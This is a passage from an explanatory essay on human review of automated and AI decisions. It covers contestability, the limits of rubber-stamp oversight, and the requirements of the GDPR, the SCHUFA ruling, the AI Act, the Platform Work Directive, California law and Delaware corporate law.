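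The officers therefore did not accept the scores automatically, and the choice of model did not determine what happened to anyone. This is reassuring if the differences between the models were mostly noise. But it does not show that the officers made good decisions, and people who pay little attention to a score will also miss any useful information in it.

In admissions, there is often no agreed right answer to measure accuracy against. This supports the reply to Green that human involvement can serve purposes other than catching errors. A person who makes a decision can be asked to justify it and can face consequences for it. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) defend a right to challenge AI decisions. They base it on due process, the principle that people should have a fair hearing before or after an authority acts against them.

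A right to contest decisions can also improve them with less work than checking every one. A refused applicant knows if the lender has confused her with somebody else, and she has a reason to say so. The reviewer then spends time on cases where someone has found a possible mistake. However, nobody complains about getting a loan they should have been refused, so complaints reveal only wrongful refusals. People with less time or confidence will also complain less.

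Neither accountability nor contestability works if the person in charge has no real authority. Someone who signs 300 recommendations a day can hardly explain them, even if they take the blame. Green's objection therefore applies to these purposes too, unless the reviewer has the time, information and power to change the outcome.

### What the law requires

Laws differ in whether a person must make the decision, must be available to review it, or need only tell those affected about it.

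| Law | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Human involvement, or in most exceptions a human review on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | People able to oversee the system |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Ending or suspending a platform worker's account | A human decision |
| California's 2026 law | Firing by AI alone | Human involvement |
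| Delaware corporate law | Membership of a company's board | Human directors |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. Other articles require the organisation to provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

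In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever a credit score implies. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score in deciding whether to grant credit. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered real authority as well as the lender's formal right to decide.

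Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These overseers generally don't have to make or approve each decision. However, for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems are used to make or assist decisions about them.

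The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and assessing creditworthiness, were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

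The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers. It has the clearest requirement of the European laws: a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or any decision that does equivalent harm. Workers are entitled to written reasons for such a decision and can ask the platform to review it, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Member states must put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

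A platform's AI can still detect suspected fraud and recommend dismissing a rider, but a person must make the final decision. Evidence from fact-checking suggests this could lower accuracy if the AI is much better than the people who decide. However, it also makes a person accountable if a rider is wrongly dismissed.

California adopted a law on AI-only firing in September 2026. Having a person review the AI's recommendation may be enough to satisfy a ban on firing by AI alone. An earlier bill, SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Employers relying mainly on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to examine its output along with other relevant information.

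Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose corporate law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. An AI therefore cannot hold a seat or vote on the board. The rule does not stop directors from asking an AI for advice, or from letting the company use one for everyday decisions under their direction, so an AI could have real authority even though people hold the formal authority at the top of the company.
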